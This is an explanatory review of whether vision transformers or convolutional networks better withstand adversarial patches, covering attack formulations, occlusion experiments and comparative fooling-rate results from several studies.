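# Whether vision transformers resist adversarial patches better than convolutional networks

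## What is being compared, and what counts as resisting a patch?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, or a printed object in a scene, that an attacker has designed to make a vision model give a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether vision transformers withstand such patches better than convolutional networks (CNNs), the older of the two main families of image-recognition model. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) concluded that they do, while *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) concluded that adversarial patches fool transformers more easily than CNNs.

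Most experiments in this dispute concern image classification. The model takes a photograph as a grid of pixel values, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual input size is 224 by 224 pixels.

### Two ways from pixels to a prediction

A CNN slides filters across an image. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern (an edge, say) occurs. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's maps. The part of the image that can influence an internal value is that value's receptive field. With 3 by 3 filters, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels in the first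 layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 7 by 7 in the third. Practical networks also shrink the maps between layers, so receptive fields grow much faster, and in the last layers of a deep network they can span the whole image. ResNet-50, a 50-layer member of the ResNet family and the most common CNN in these comparisons, ends with a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, which it averages into one vector to compute the class scores.

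A vision transformer first cuts the image into squares. In the original design, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), an image of height $H$ and width $W$ becomes $N = HW/P^2$ squares of side $P$. Papers usually call these squares patches, but "image tile" avoids confusion with the attacker's patch. With $P = 16$, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 image tiles, each containing 256 pixels, or 0.51% of the image.

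Each image tile has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these values by a learned matrix to get a vector, the token, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the tile's position. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which corresponds to no part of the image. The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the "Base" size). Each layer consists of self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the class token alone.

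Earlier language models already used forms of self-attention. The version in vision transformers, called scaled dot-product attention, comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built the first transformer around it and used it to translate text. The formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

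The model computes the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the current tokens, using three learned weight matrices. Row $i$ of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ holds the query, key and value of token $i$, respectively, and the value is the content that the token can pass on. The product $QK^{\top}$, where $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, is a 197 by 197 table of scores containing the dot product of every query with every key. Dot products tend to grow with $d$, the length of a query or key vector, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a range where the model can still learn. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials in its row, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying by $V$ then gives each token a weighted average of all the values. A layer does this several times in parallel with different learned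 matrices, and each copy is called an attention head.

Self-attention differs from convolution in two ways that matter for patches. First, a single self-attention layer connects every position with every other, whereas convolutions, as Vaswani and colleagues point out, need a stack of layers to link distant positions. Second, a CNN applies the same filter weights to every image, while a transformer computes its attention weights from each image's content, so the content of an image tile affects how much it counts.

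Two given models differ in training recipe as well as architecture. The recipe includes the data, the augmentation (random alterations of the training images), the optimiser and other settings. A common pairing is ResNet-50 with DeiT-small, a vision transformer that Touvron and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone with heavy augmentation. The two are similar in size, with about 23 and 22 million parameters, but their standard published versions were trained with different recipes. A difference in their resistance to patches may therefore have nothing to do with attention or convolution.

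### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct class and $f$ the model. The attacker marks out a region with a mask $m$, a grid the size of the image with ones inside the region and zeros elsewhere. In the formulation of Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ holds the attacker's pixels and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Outside the region the photograph is untouched. Inside it, $\delta$ replaces the photograph completely. The attack is the search for

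$$\arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\,y\big),$$

with $\mathcal{L}$ a loss, a number that is larger the worse the model does on the correct class.

The attacker wants the prediction to be wrong, but a yes-or-no measure of success doesn't show which way to change a pixel. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, note that attackers therefore typically use the cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The standard procedure fills the region with random pixels, computes the gradient of this loss with respect to those pixels, moves each one a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips values that leave the permitted range, and repeats. Gu and colleagues run 10,000 repetitions, while Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, run 250 with a different optimiser. The search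 isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging patch, so when it fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor.

A patch attack differs from the better-known kind of adversarial example, in which the attacker may change every pixel, but each only imperceptibly. A patch attacker can change only a few pixels, but has almost total freedom over them. Patch attacks are also a practical concern. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) explains that an attacker can print the pattern and place it in the physical world, where it enters the input of any camera system that has it in view.

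### What the attacker may do

"Patch attack" covers a family of set-ups, and two papers that use the phrase may be testing quite different things.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its gradients, and optimises the patch against it. Without that access, the attacker may optimise a patch on other available models and hope that it transfers to the target. For example, *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tests ten classifiers, two of them transformers, with patches that other researchers had optimised against three CNNs, so the transformers face patches tuned to a different kind of network.

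The attacker may also tailor the patch to one image or make it universal, so that a single pattern works on many. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did the latter by maximising an average over random images, locations, rotations and scales:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

Here $A$ pastes patch $p$ onto image $x$ at location $l$ after transformation $t$, and $\hat y$ is a class the attacker has picked in advance, such as "toaster". This makes the attack targeted, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. Fooling a model with a universal patch is harder because the patch cannot be tailored to a particular photograph, and it generally needs more area. Gu and colleagues exclude both universal and black-box attacks (those without access to the model) from their own comparison,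 arguing that neither achieves much with a single image tile.

Patch sizes vary widely between studies. Fu and colleagues attack one to four image tiles, or 0.5% to 2% of the image. Karmon and colleagues use one square of about 2%. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) paste squares of up to 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a standard input. They try positions every two pixels across the whole image, while other studies fix the location beforehand. Fu and colleagues' attacker selects the tile that receives the most attention from the other tiles in the unaltered photograph.

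In a vision transformer, a patch's location also determines how it aligns with the tile grid, which has no direct counterpart in a CNN. A 16 by 16 pixel patch that exactly covers one image tile controls everything about that tile's token except its position. If the patch moves eight pixels right and eight down, it covers a quarter of each of four tiles. The attacked area is the same, but the attacker now has only partial control of four tokens. The share of altered pixels within an attacked tile is its perturbation density, which is 100% when the patch is aligned and 25% after the shift.

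Finally, studies differ in the pixel values they allow. Most allow any value a real image could contain. Karmon and colleagues also try a version in which values may exceed that range, which no printed sticker could reproduce. Fu and colleagues include a mild variant that limits how far the altered pixels may differ from the originals.

### Three ways of keeping score

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The fooling rate is the share of originally correct images that the attack turns wrong. A more resistant model has higher robust accuracy and a lower fooling rate. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of images that both compared models classify correctly without a patch, and $Q$ is the number of those that the attacked model then gets wrong. Some papers report an attack success rate,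 which may be the same as the fooling rate, as it is in Kimhi and colleagues, where the base is the images that one model originally classified correctly. In a targeted attack, the success rate may count only the images pushed into the attacker's chosen class.

Robust accuracy and fooling rate can put two models in opposite orders. Take 1,000 test images and two invented models:

| | Correct without patch | Turned wrong by patch | Fooling rate | Robust accuracy |
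|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 400 | 50% | 40% |
| Model B | 600 | 240 | 40% | 36% |

Model B looks more robust by fooling rate, and model A by robust accuracy. The measures disagree only because A classified more images correctly before the patch was applied. If the fooling rate is calculated only over images the model originally got right, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy (accuracy without a patch) times one minus the fooling rate, ignoring the occasional image that a patch happens to correct. This conversion fails with Gu and colleagues' shared set of images, because the set leaves out every image that only one of the models gets right. A 40% in one paper may therefore not be comparable to a 40% in another.

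Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a defence provably keeps the correct prediction against every patch of a stated size. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the condition as $D(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in the attacker's permitted set, where $D$ is the defended model and $y$ is the correct label. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under such patches, whatever the attacker knows. Robust accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attacker under the same rules, since a better search might break more images. If a defence has a certified accuracy of 40% and keeps 55% under the strongest patch anyone has tried, its worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures.

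### Missing, damaged and hostile content

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "robust", which covers at least three abilities. The first is coping with missing content. Naseer and colleagues test this by setting the pixels of some image tiles to zero; blacking out 100 of the 196 tiles removes 51% of the image. The second is coping with natural corruption, which Gu and colleagues test by applying 15 kinds of ordinary image damage at full severity to randomly chosen tiles. The third is coping with content that an attacker has optimised.

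Resisting an optimised patch is much harder than tolerating occlusion or natural corruption. An image tile has 768 colour values with 256 possible settings each, so it can hold $256^{768}$ different contents. Blacking it out tests one of them, and natural corruption tests a handful more, none selected to do harm. An optimised patch comes from searching the whole set for the content that harms this model's performance most. A model that no content in a given region can fool will also tolerate a black square there, but a model that does very well with half the image missing could still fail on one adversarial tile.

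### Why global attention might help or hurt

The optimistic hypothesis is that attention lets a transformer discount a bad region. Attention weights depend on content, so tokens from an uninformative or damaged area can receive low weights while the prediction relies on the rest of the image. Naseer and colleagues describe this as a flexible and dynamic receptive field. A CNN cannot adjust as directly because its filters apply the same weights to a patch as to the rest of the image.

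The opposing hypothesis is that global attention spreads the influence of a corrupted region. In the first layer of a CNN, a patch can affect only the values whose small windows overlap it, and its effect widens layer by layer. In a transformer, every token, including the class token, can take in content from the patch in the first layer. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that the ability to reason about the whole scene at once can be a major vulnerability if the attacker can draw the other tokens' attention to the patch.

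Both hypotheses follow from the same formula. Suppose that 196 of the 197 tokens have equal scores in some row of the attention table. If the remaining token scores 5 lower, after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, its weight is about 0.003% and it contributes almost nothing to the average. If it scores 5 higher, its weight is 43%, and at 8 higher it is 94%. The softmax allows either outcome. The scores depend on the token's key, and the key depends on the pixels in the image tile, which a patch attacker controls. A black or blurred square is not designed to change that score. The dispute is therefore largely about how far an attacker can change it in a trained model, using the few pixels that a given experiment allows.

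## Why did early studies find transformers more robust?

Most of the early evidence that transformers were more robust came from tests on damaged images rather than adversarial attacks. When researchers blacked out or corrupted parts of photographs, transformers lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks, often far more slowly.

### Removing image tiles

Naseer and colleagues ran the best-known test, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They chose which image tiles to black out in three ways. In the random version, they averaged the results over five random draws of tiles. In the foreground version, they removed the tiles most likely to show the main object, which they located with DINO, a separate vision transformer whose attention tends to outline objects. In the background version, they removed the tiles that DINO's attention marked as least important.

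With half the tiles removed at random, DeiT-small classified 70% of images correctly. ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-base, a larger version of DeiT-small with 86 million parameters, scored 37% with only about 20 of the 196 tiles left. Transformers also did better when tiles were removed from the foreground or the background instead of at random.

Blacking out tiles also changed ResNet-50's internal values more than DeiT-base's. Naseer and colleagues took the vector from which each model computes its class scores (the final class token in a transformer, the last feature vector in ResNet-50) and correlated its values for the intact and blacked-out images. A correlation of 1 means the pattern of values survived, and 0 means nothing recognisable did. With half the tiles removed, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-base and 0.13 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's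 vector changed more with a quarter of the tiles removed (0.32) than DeiT-base's did with three quarters removed (0.56).

A black square that exactly covers an image tile ruins one token and leaves the others clean, whereas a CNN's filters run across the square's edges. This could have favored transformers, so Naseer and colleagues also shifted the squares off the grid, changed their size, and blacked out scattered single pixels. Transformers kept their lead throughout, although they did best when the squares matched the tile grid. The lead narrowed considerably with squares of 56 by 56 pixels, perhaps because a few such squares can cover every useful part of an object, which would hurt any model. A stronger CNN, RegNetY, did better than ResNet-50 but still trailed DeiT-tiny, the smallest DeiT model.

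Naseer and colleagues attribute this to attention. They averaged DeiT-base's attention maps over the whole validation set, with the same tiles blacked out in every image. The early layers attended everywhere, while the later ones concentrated on the tiles still visible. The position vectors added to the tokens seem unlikely to help the model reconstruct what was missing, a possibility they also considered, because a transformer without those vectors still performed reasonably well on images whose tiles they had shuffled.

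### Corrupting image tiles

Gu and colleagues tested ordinary image damage, and with better-matched models. They trained ResNet-50 with exactly the recipe used for DeiT-small, which brought the two to similar accuracy on clean images (78.8% and 79.9%), and did the same for the smaller pair of ResNet-18 and DeiT-tiny. They then applied their 15 kinds of corruption, which include noise, blur and fog, to randomly chosen tiles in 10,000 images. These are the resulting fooling rates, averaged over all the kinds:

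| Corrupted tiles (of 196) | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 160 | 43.4% | 22.1% | 56.4% | 35.8% |
| 196 | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

The transformers did better in every row, but the size of their advantage varies. DeiT-small's fooling rate is well under half of ResNet-50's at 96 tiles, but almost four fifths of it at 196, when no clean tile is left. This would fit with much of the advantage coming from relying on clean tiles instead of damaged ones. That can't explain all of it, because DeiT-small keeps some advantage even when every tile is corrupted.

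Gu and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in attention maps. They used attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers to estimate how much each image tile contributes to the final class token. When corrupted tiles covered part of the main object, DeiT gave them much less attention than the rest of the object. When the corruption was in the background, most of the attention stayed on the object. They also averaged ResNet's feature maps into a single map, which looked almost the same with and without the corruption, suggesting that ResNet treated corrupted regions like any others.

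These maps are weaker evidence than the fooling rates because they illustrate individual images and were made with a different tool for each architecture. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no fair way to visualise both models on this kind of damage.

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, covered about half of each of 80 photographs with stripes. For images that a model still classified correctly, they measured how much of its strongest activation fell on the stripes. With black stripes, the figure for the final layer was 65% in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and 50% in ResNet-101, a CNN. A model that ignored the stripes should score far lower, which suggests that neither model did. However, the transformer's figure varied a lot between images, and the visualisation method was designed for CNNs,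 so this result isn't conclusive either.

### Did the black squares themselves mislead the CNN?

When a tile is blacked out, the model still receives a black square, which may influence its prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting errors "missingness bias". The paper is about tools that explain a model's prediction by removing parts of the image, but its experiment is directly relevant to ResNet-50's collapse to 0.1%.

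They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, both with only light augmentation, and removed tiles from 10,000 validation images. They painted the tiles black for the ResNet and deleted the corresponding tokens for the transformer. Tokens can be deleted because self-attention works with any number of them, whereas a CNN needs a complete grid of pixels.

As Jain and colleagues covered more of the image with black squares, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, especially "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph with black squares scattered over a regular grid looks a bit like a crossword. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least important tiles were removed first, so the loss of useful content can't be the only cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the old ones.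 The transformer tended to keep its answer or switch to a related class, in one example from "flatworm" to "sea slug".

The comparison was uneven because the transformer had tokens deleted, while the ResNet was given images with black squares. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated it with black squares for both models. The transformer did worse than it had with deleted tokens, but still much better than the ResNet. So the two trained models really do differ, and DeiT's heavy augmentation can't be the only reason.

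When they retrained both models with half the tiles removed from each training image, the ResNet held on to its predictions far better than the standard version did, while the transformer hardly changed. A CNN can evidently use the visible half of an image once it has learned to ignore black squares. The 0.1% therefore reflects how unfamiliar those images were to a standard ResNet-50 more than it reflects the limits of convolution.

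An appendix experiment by Naseer and colleagues suggests the same thing. They shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 canvas. This removed no part of the object, but it made the object smaller and left about two thirds of the canvas black. DeiT-small classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. They reasonably present this as evidence that transformers can find useful content wherever it is in the image, but it also shows that ResNet-50 can fail almost completely when the whole object is visible.

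Using black probably hurt the CNNs further. King and colleagues compared black stripes with stripes in colours taken from the object or the surrounding scene. Older CNNs such as ResNet did worst with black and best with scene colours. ViT and MaxViT, a transformer that also uses convolutions, did worst with scene colours, though the differences were small. But Jain and colleagues still found missingness bias in ResNets when they filled the tiles with the dataset's average colour or random colours. Blurring the tiles reduced the bias, but a blurred tile still shows some of its original content.

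### Does the gap persist in later studies?

It does, but it is much smaller than 70% against 0.1%, and it depends on what covers the object.

Real obstructions lower ResNet-50's accuracy but don't make it collapse. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, built a dataset from video frames in which real objects hide parts of animals and other targets from 23 classes. They fine-tuned each model only on unobstructed images. On a subset of 552 images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% with the target in full view to 58.7% with more than half of it hidden. Transformers were generally more accurate on obstructed images, but also on unobstructed ones. Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, lost 17.4 percentage points, the same as ResNet-50, while DeiT-base lost 11.9. From the full dataset, Kassaw and colleagues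 concluded that all the models degrade at about the same rate and that none has an advantage specific to occlusion.

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found a clearer advantage for the transformer, but only for some kinds of cover. They compared two versions of CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with their captions. One version uses a scaled-up ResNet and the other a ViT-B/16, and both identified 34.8% of the uncovered vehicles correctly. The researchers covered between 0% and 100% of each image in grey, averaged the accuracy over all these levels, and divided by the accuracy on uncovered images, so a model that lost no accuracy would score 100%. When the grey was scattered over the image in small pieces, the transformer scored 60.0% and the ResNet 38.2%. When a single grey block advanced from one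 side, the transformer scored 74.8% and the ResNet 72.2%. This smaller difference may be due to chance, because the dataset was small and private and the researchers ran each evaluation only once.

The transformer again did far better with stripes. In the study by King and colleagues, ViT-B/16 classified 71 of the 80 photographs correctly under every stripe colour, and ResNet-101 only 18. Most of these later figures for CNNs come from ResNets, so they are weak evidence about newer designs such as ConvNeXt, which borrows several features from transformers.

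Transformers also differ in how much accuracy they lose when part of the input is masked. In *Growing to See* (2026), two versions of the same large vision transformer, pretrained differently, kept about 75% and 52% of their clean accuracy with half the input masked.

### From damaged images to attacks

The transformers' advantage in these studies may not extend to adversarial patches. The large gaps appear when dozens of image tiles are black or corrupted, whereas a typical patch attack on a transformer changes between one and four. Gu and colleagues report that four naturally corrupted tiles hardly affect either DeiT or ResNet. A patch is also usually one compact region, and van Woerden and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage almost disappeared when the covered area was compact.

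The more basic problem is that this kind of damage does not adapt to the model. DeiT may well give little attention to a foggy tile, but an attacker with access to the gradients can search for pixels that attract its attention.

Naseer and colleagues ran one test with optimised patches, and it also favoured transformers. They made universal patches using Brown and colleagues' method, but with an untargeted attack. The pixels inside the patch could take any value. They optimised patches against individual models and averaged the results over five runs on the ImageNet validation set. Transformers kept higher accuracy than the CNN, even when they had fewer parameters. Naseer and colleagues do not state the patch size in the text or captions, so the result is hard to compare with those of other studies.

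Training also affected robustness in this test. Naseer and colleagues included models trained on a version of ImageNet that replaces natural textures with painted ones, to make models rely on shape. Both the transformers and the CNN trained this way were significantly more vulnerable than their counterparts trained on ordinary photographs.

This is better evidence than any number of black squares, because the patch was at least designed to cause errors. But a universal patch is a weaker attack than a tailored one, and an inequality makes the difference precise. Fix the patch's size and position, and let $e(x,\delta)$ equal 1 if pattern $\delta$ makes the model misclassify image $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

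$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[e(x,\delta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,e(x,\delta)\Big].$$

The left side is the error rate under the best universal patch, and the right side is the error rate when the attacker can choose a new $\delta$ for each image. The right side can't be smaller, because the attacker could always reuse the universal patch.

Tailoring a patch to each image can strengthen the attack much more against some models than others. Suppose a transformer can be fooled on nearly every image, but each image needs a different patch. The transformer would look robust against universal patches and do terribly against tailored ones. A CNN with fewer weaknesses, but ones that many images share, would look weak against universal patches and hold up better than the transformer against tailored ones. We therefore can't infer how models rank under tailored patches from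 how they rank under universal ones.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found that transformers also resisted another kind of attack, faint changes spread over the whole image, better than convolutional networks did. But when Gu and colleagues optimised a small patch for each image, the same DeiT models that had coped better with noise and fog were easier to fool than the convolutional networks.

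## Which architecture fails more often when a patch is optimised against it?

When an attacker has full access to the model and can rewrite whole image tiles, plain vision transformers usually fail more often than ResNets of similar size. The gap varies a lot between pairs of models, and ResNets can fail more often if the attacker is limited to a few pixels in each tile or must keep the changes faint.

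### The same attack on matched models

The cleanest comparison comes from Gu and colleagues, who used their matched pairs of DeiT and ResNet models again. They made a separate patch for every image and attacked between one and four image tiles at a time, with any colour that a normal image can contain. Each gradient step moved a colour value by 2 of its 255 levels, and every patch exactly covered tiles of DeiT's grid. These are the fooling rates:

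| Attacked tiles | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

A single tile fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50. With two tiles, DeiT-small got fewer than 5% of the images right, while ResNet-50 got about 41%. With three or more, the transformers got almost no images right, so the gap narrowed only because the ResNets failed more often. When Gu and colleagues attacked one larger square instead, it also fooled DeiT-small more often, until it was large enough to fool both models every time.

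Two tiles also fool the networks more often than two independent attempts would. If each tile independently had a 61.5% chance of fooling DeiT-small, a pair would succeed on 85% of images, but the actual rate is 95.4%. For ResNet-50, the same calculation gives 52%, and the actual rate is 59.3%. The attacker optimises both tiles together, so their effects can add up inside the network even when neither tile would be enough alone.

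The sample may be smaller than it looks. Gu and colleagues averaged each rate over 19,600 attacked images, which is exactly 100 times the 196 tile positions and suggests that they attacked 100 photographs at every position. Even 100 photographs are enough to trust a gap of 31 points, but not a gap of one or two.

DeiT also did worse in a targeted attack, with a randomly chosen target class for each image. With one tile, the fooling rate was 24.9% for DeiT-small against 7.4% for ResNet-50, and 32.3% for DeiT-tiny against 15.4% for ResNet-18. DeiT-small's rate was more than three times ResNet-50's, compared with twice in the untargeted attack.

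The attacker also needed fewer steps against the transformers. Successful attacks took an average of 65 steps on DeiT-tiny and 342 on ResNet-18. The averages were 294 on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet-50. The step count is at best a rough guide to robustness, because DeiT-small took more than four times as many steps as DeiT-tiny even though one tile eventually fooled the two about equally often.

### Where the patch does its damage

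Gu and colleagues also mapped the fooling rate at each of the 196 tile positions. Patches near the centre of the image fooled the ResNets much more often than patches near the edges, but position made little difference for the DeiT models.

The main object in an ImageNet photograph tends to be in the middle, so the ResNet pattern might just mean that patches work best on top of the object. To test this, the researchers attacked a ResNet on images whose main object was in a corner, and the centre was still the most vulnerable position. They then attacked DeiT on images with the object in the middle, and its vulnerability map stayed even. They conclude that the two patterns come from the architectures and not from the photographs. They conjecture that the patterns differ because a pixel in the centre can influence more of a ResNet's internal values than a pixel in a corner can, whereas every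 tile in a transformer interacts with all the others on equal terms. The experiment doesn't test this mechanism directly.

Given this map, an attacker who can't choose where the patch ends up will be much less effective against a ResNet but only slightly less effective against a DeiT. ResNets will therefore look weaker in a study that lets the attacker pick the best tile than in one that averages over all positions, while transformers will look about the same in both.

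### Official models and a different attack

Fu and colleagues let the attacker choose which tiles of the image to alter. They attacked 2,500 ImageNet validation images using the official published versions of DeiT and ResNet, whose training recipes differ. Against DeiT, the attacker chose tiles by the attention they receive in the fifth layer. ResNets have no attention weights, so there the attacker chose the tiles with the highest saliency, meaning the largest average gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

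Their full attack, Patch-Fool, also rewards a patch for attracting attention, which has no equivalent in a CNN. In one set of tests they dropped that reward and attacked every model with the cross-entropy loss alone. Those tests give the fairest comparison in the paper. Here "chosen" means attention for the transformers and saliency for the ResNets, and the figures are robust accuracies:

| Model | One random tile | One chosen tile | Two chosen tiles |
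|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 5.21% | 4.01% | 0.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43% | 12.66% | 2.60% |
| DeiT-small | 7.41% | 6.25% | 0.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | 6.65% |
| DeiT-base | 24.76% | 22.12% | 1.32% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | 7.41% |

When the attack uses one chosen tile, ResNet-50 still classifies almost four times as many images correctly as DeiT-small. The largest models nearly tie, with accuracies of 22.12% for DeiT-base and 22.64% for ResNet-152, a difference of 13 images out of 2,500. The gap between these two only becomes clear with a second tile, which reduces accuracy to 7.41% for ResNet-152 and 1.32% for DeiT-base.

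The near tie also depends on letting the attacker choose the tile. With a random tile, ResNet-152 is more than seven points ahead. Choosing the tile lowers ResNet-152 by 9.5 points and DeiT-base by only 2.6, as the position maps would lead us to expect. If the attacker uses saliency to choose the tile for both models, DeiT-base is slightly ahead, at 24.67%. But attention is better for finding a transformer's weak spots here, so an attacker with full access would use it. Adding the reward for attracting attention lowers DeiT-base further, to 18.95%.

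Fu and colleagues retested the smallest pair after adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that have been attacked during training. These training attacks made faint changes across the whole image instead of using patches. The training helped both models considerably. Under the full one-tile attack, DeiT-tiny's accuracy rose from 4.01% to 22.48%, almost matching ResNet-18's 23.48%. The gap widened again under the two-tile attack, with DeiT-tiny at 6.25% and ResNet-18 at 11.58%.

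#### How strong were the attacks?

The two studies rank the models in the same order but report very different fooling rates, even though their DeiT-small models should be nearly the same. Both groups used the same architecture and training recipe, and the clean accuracies are 79.5% and 79.9%. With a random tile, Fu and colleagues' robust accuracy of 7.41% converts to a fooling rate of 91%, while Gu and colleagues reported 61.5%.

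Gu and colleagues count only images that both models classify correctly, which might explain part of this, but can explain very little. Fu and colleagues' DeiT-small and ResNet-50 must agree on the correct label for at least 55.7% of images (79.53 + 76.15 − 100). Even if every image still classified correctly after the attack were among these, the fooling rate for them would be at least 86.7%.

So Fu and colleagues' attack must have been stronger, although it took only 250 steps and the other took 10,000. Their optimiser adapts the step size for each pixel, and they started with large steps and gradually shrank them. They also describe the changes to each pixel as unlimited, so some patches may have contained values that no real image could have. Whatever the reason, 10,000 steps had not found the worst patch for DeiT-small. ResNet-50 also did worse in Fu and colleagues' study, with a fooling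 rate of 58.5% for a random tile against 30.6% in the other study, but the two studies' ResNet-50 models also differed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) independently tested Patch-Fool on one random tile in each of 2,500 images. Accuracy under attack was 4.9% for DeiT-tiny, 6.6% for DeiT-small and 25.4% for DeiT-base, all within a point of Fu and colleagues' figures. Two other plain transformers did worse than their DeiT counterparts, with 0.1% for a small ViT and 12.2% for a ViT-B/16. Du and colleagues tested no CNN. They focused on VMamba, which works mainly by passing information along scans across the image rather than by ordinary convolution or global attention, and its accuracy under attack was between 51% and 60%.

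### What happens with newer models?

DeiT and ResNet are both old designs, and few white-box comparisons include newer models from both families. The broadest is *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers*, by Joshi, Akula and colleagues. They attacked more than 20 models from a public library, each with the best training available for it, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker chose the tiles with the largest gradients and could change their pixels without limit. Joshi and colleagues also searched for the attack settings that worked best on each model.

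The last column of this table is for a different attack, which may change 256 pixels (one tile's worth) anywhere in the image.

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | One tile | 256 scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 80.10% | 38.33% | 9.03% |
| ResNet-101-D | CNN | 82.10% | 54.53% | 33.78% |
| ConvNeXt V2-base | CNN | 86.72% | 64.47% | 44.77% |
| DeiT III-small | transformer | 81.46% | 21.34% | 4.14% |
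| DeiT III-base | transformer | 83.61% | 44.87% | 12.51% |
| ViT | transformer | 85.03% | 59.46% | 25.44% |
| BEiT-base | transformer | 84.69% | 54.46% | 29.28% |
| Swin-base | transformer, local attention | 85.11% | 73.11% | 48.65% |

DeiT III is a later training recipe for the same kind of transformer as DeiT. BEiT is a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, and ConvNeXt V2 is pretrained in a similar way.

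Joshi and colleagues conclude that transformers are much more sensitive to these attacks than the best current convolutional networks. Their results support this for ConvNeXt V2 against plain transformers of about the same size. One tile turned 26% of ConvNeXt V2-base's correct answers wrong, compared with 30% for ViT, 36% for BEiT-base and 46% for DeiT III-base. But the plain ViT beat all three ResNets in the study, including a wide ResNet that kept only 34.59%, and DeiT III-base beat ResNet-50. The best model in the table is also a transformer, though one with local attention. The one-tile results therefore don't show that transformers do worse than CNNs in general, and the choice of CNN matters as much as the choice between families.

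Model size doesn't explain the spread either. Among the DeiT III models, robust accuracy is 21.34% for small, 46.59% for medium, 44.87% for base, 55.27% for large and 21.87% for huge. One might have expected the huge model to do best, because its 14-pixel image tiles don't match the 16-pixel attack squares.

The case against transformers is stronger when the attacker can use more tiles. Joshi and colleagues tried up to 20 and found that transformers' accuracy dropped sharply with as few as four, while CNNs stayed more accurate at the higher tile counts. CLIP did badly even with a single tile. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned for ImageNet by other researchers did better with fewer tiles, but their accuracy also fell to nearly zero beyond four.

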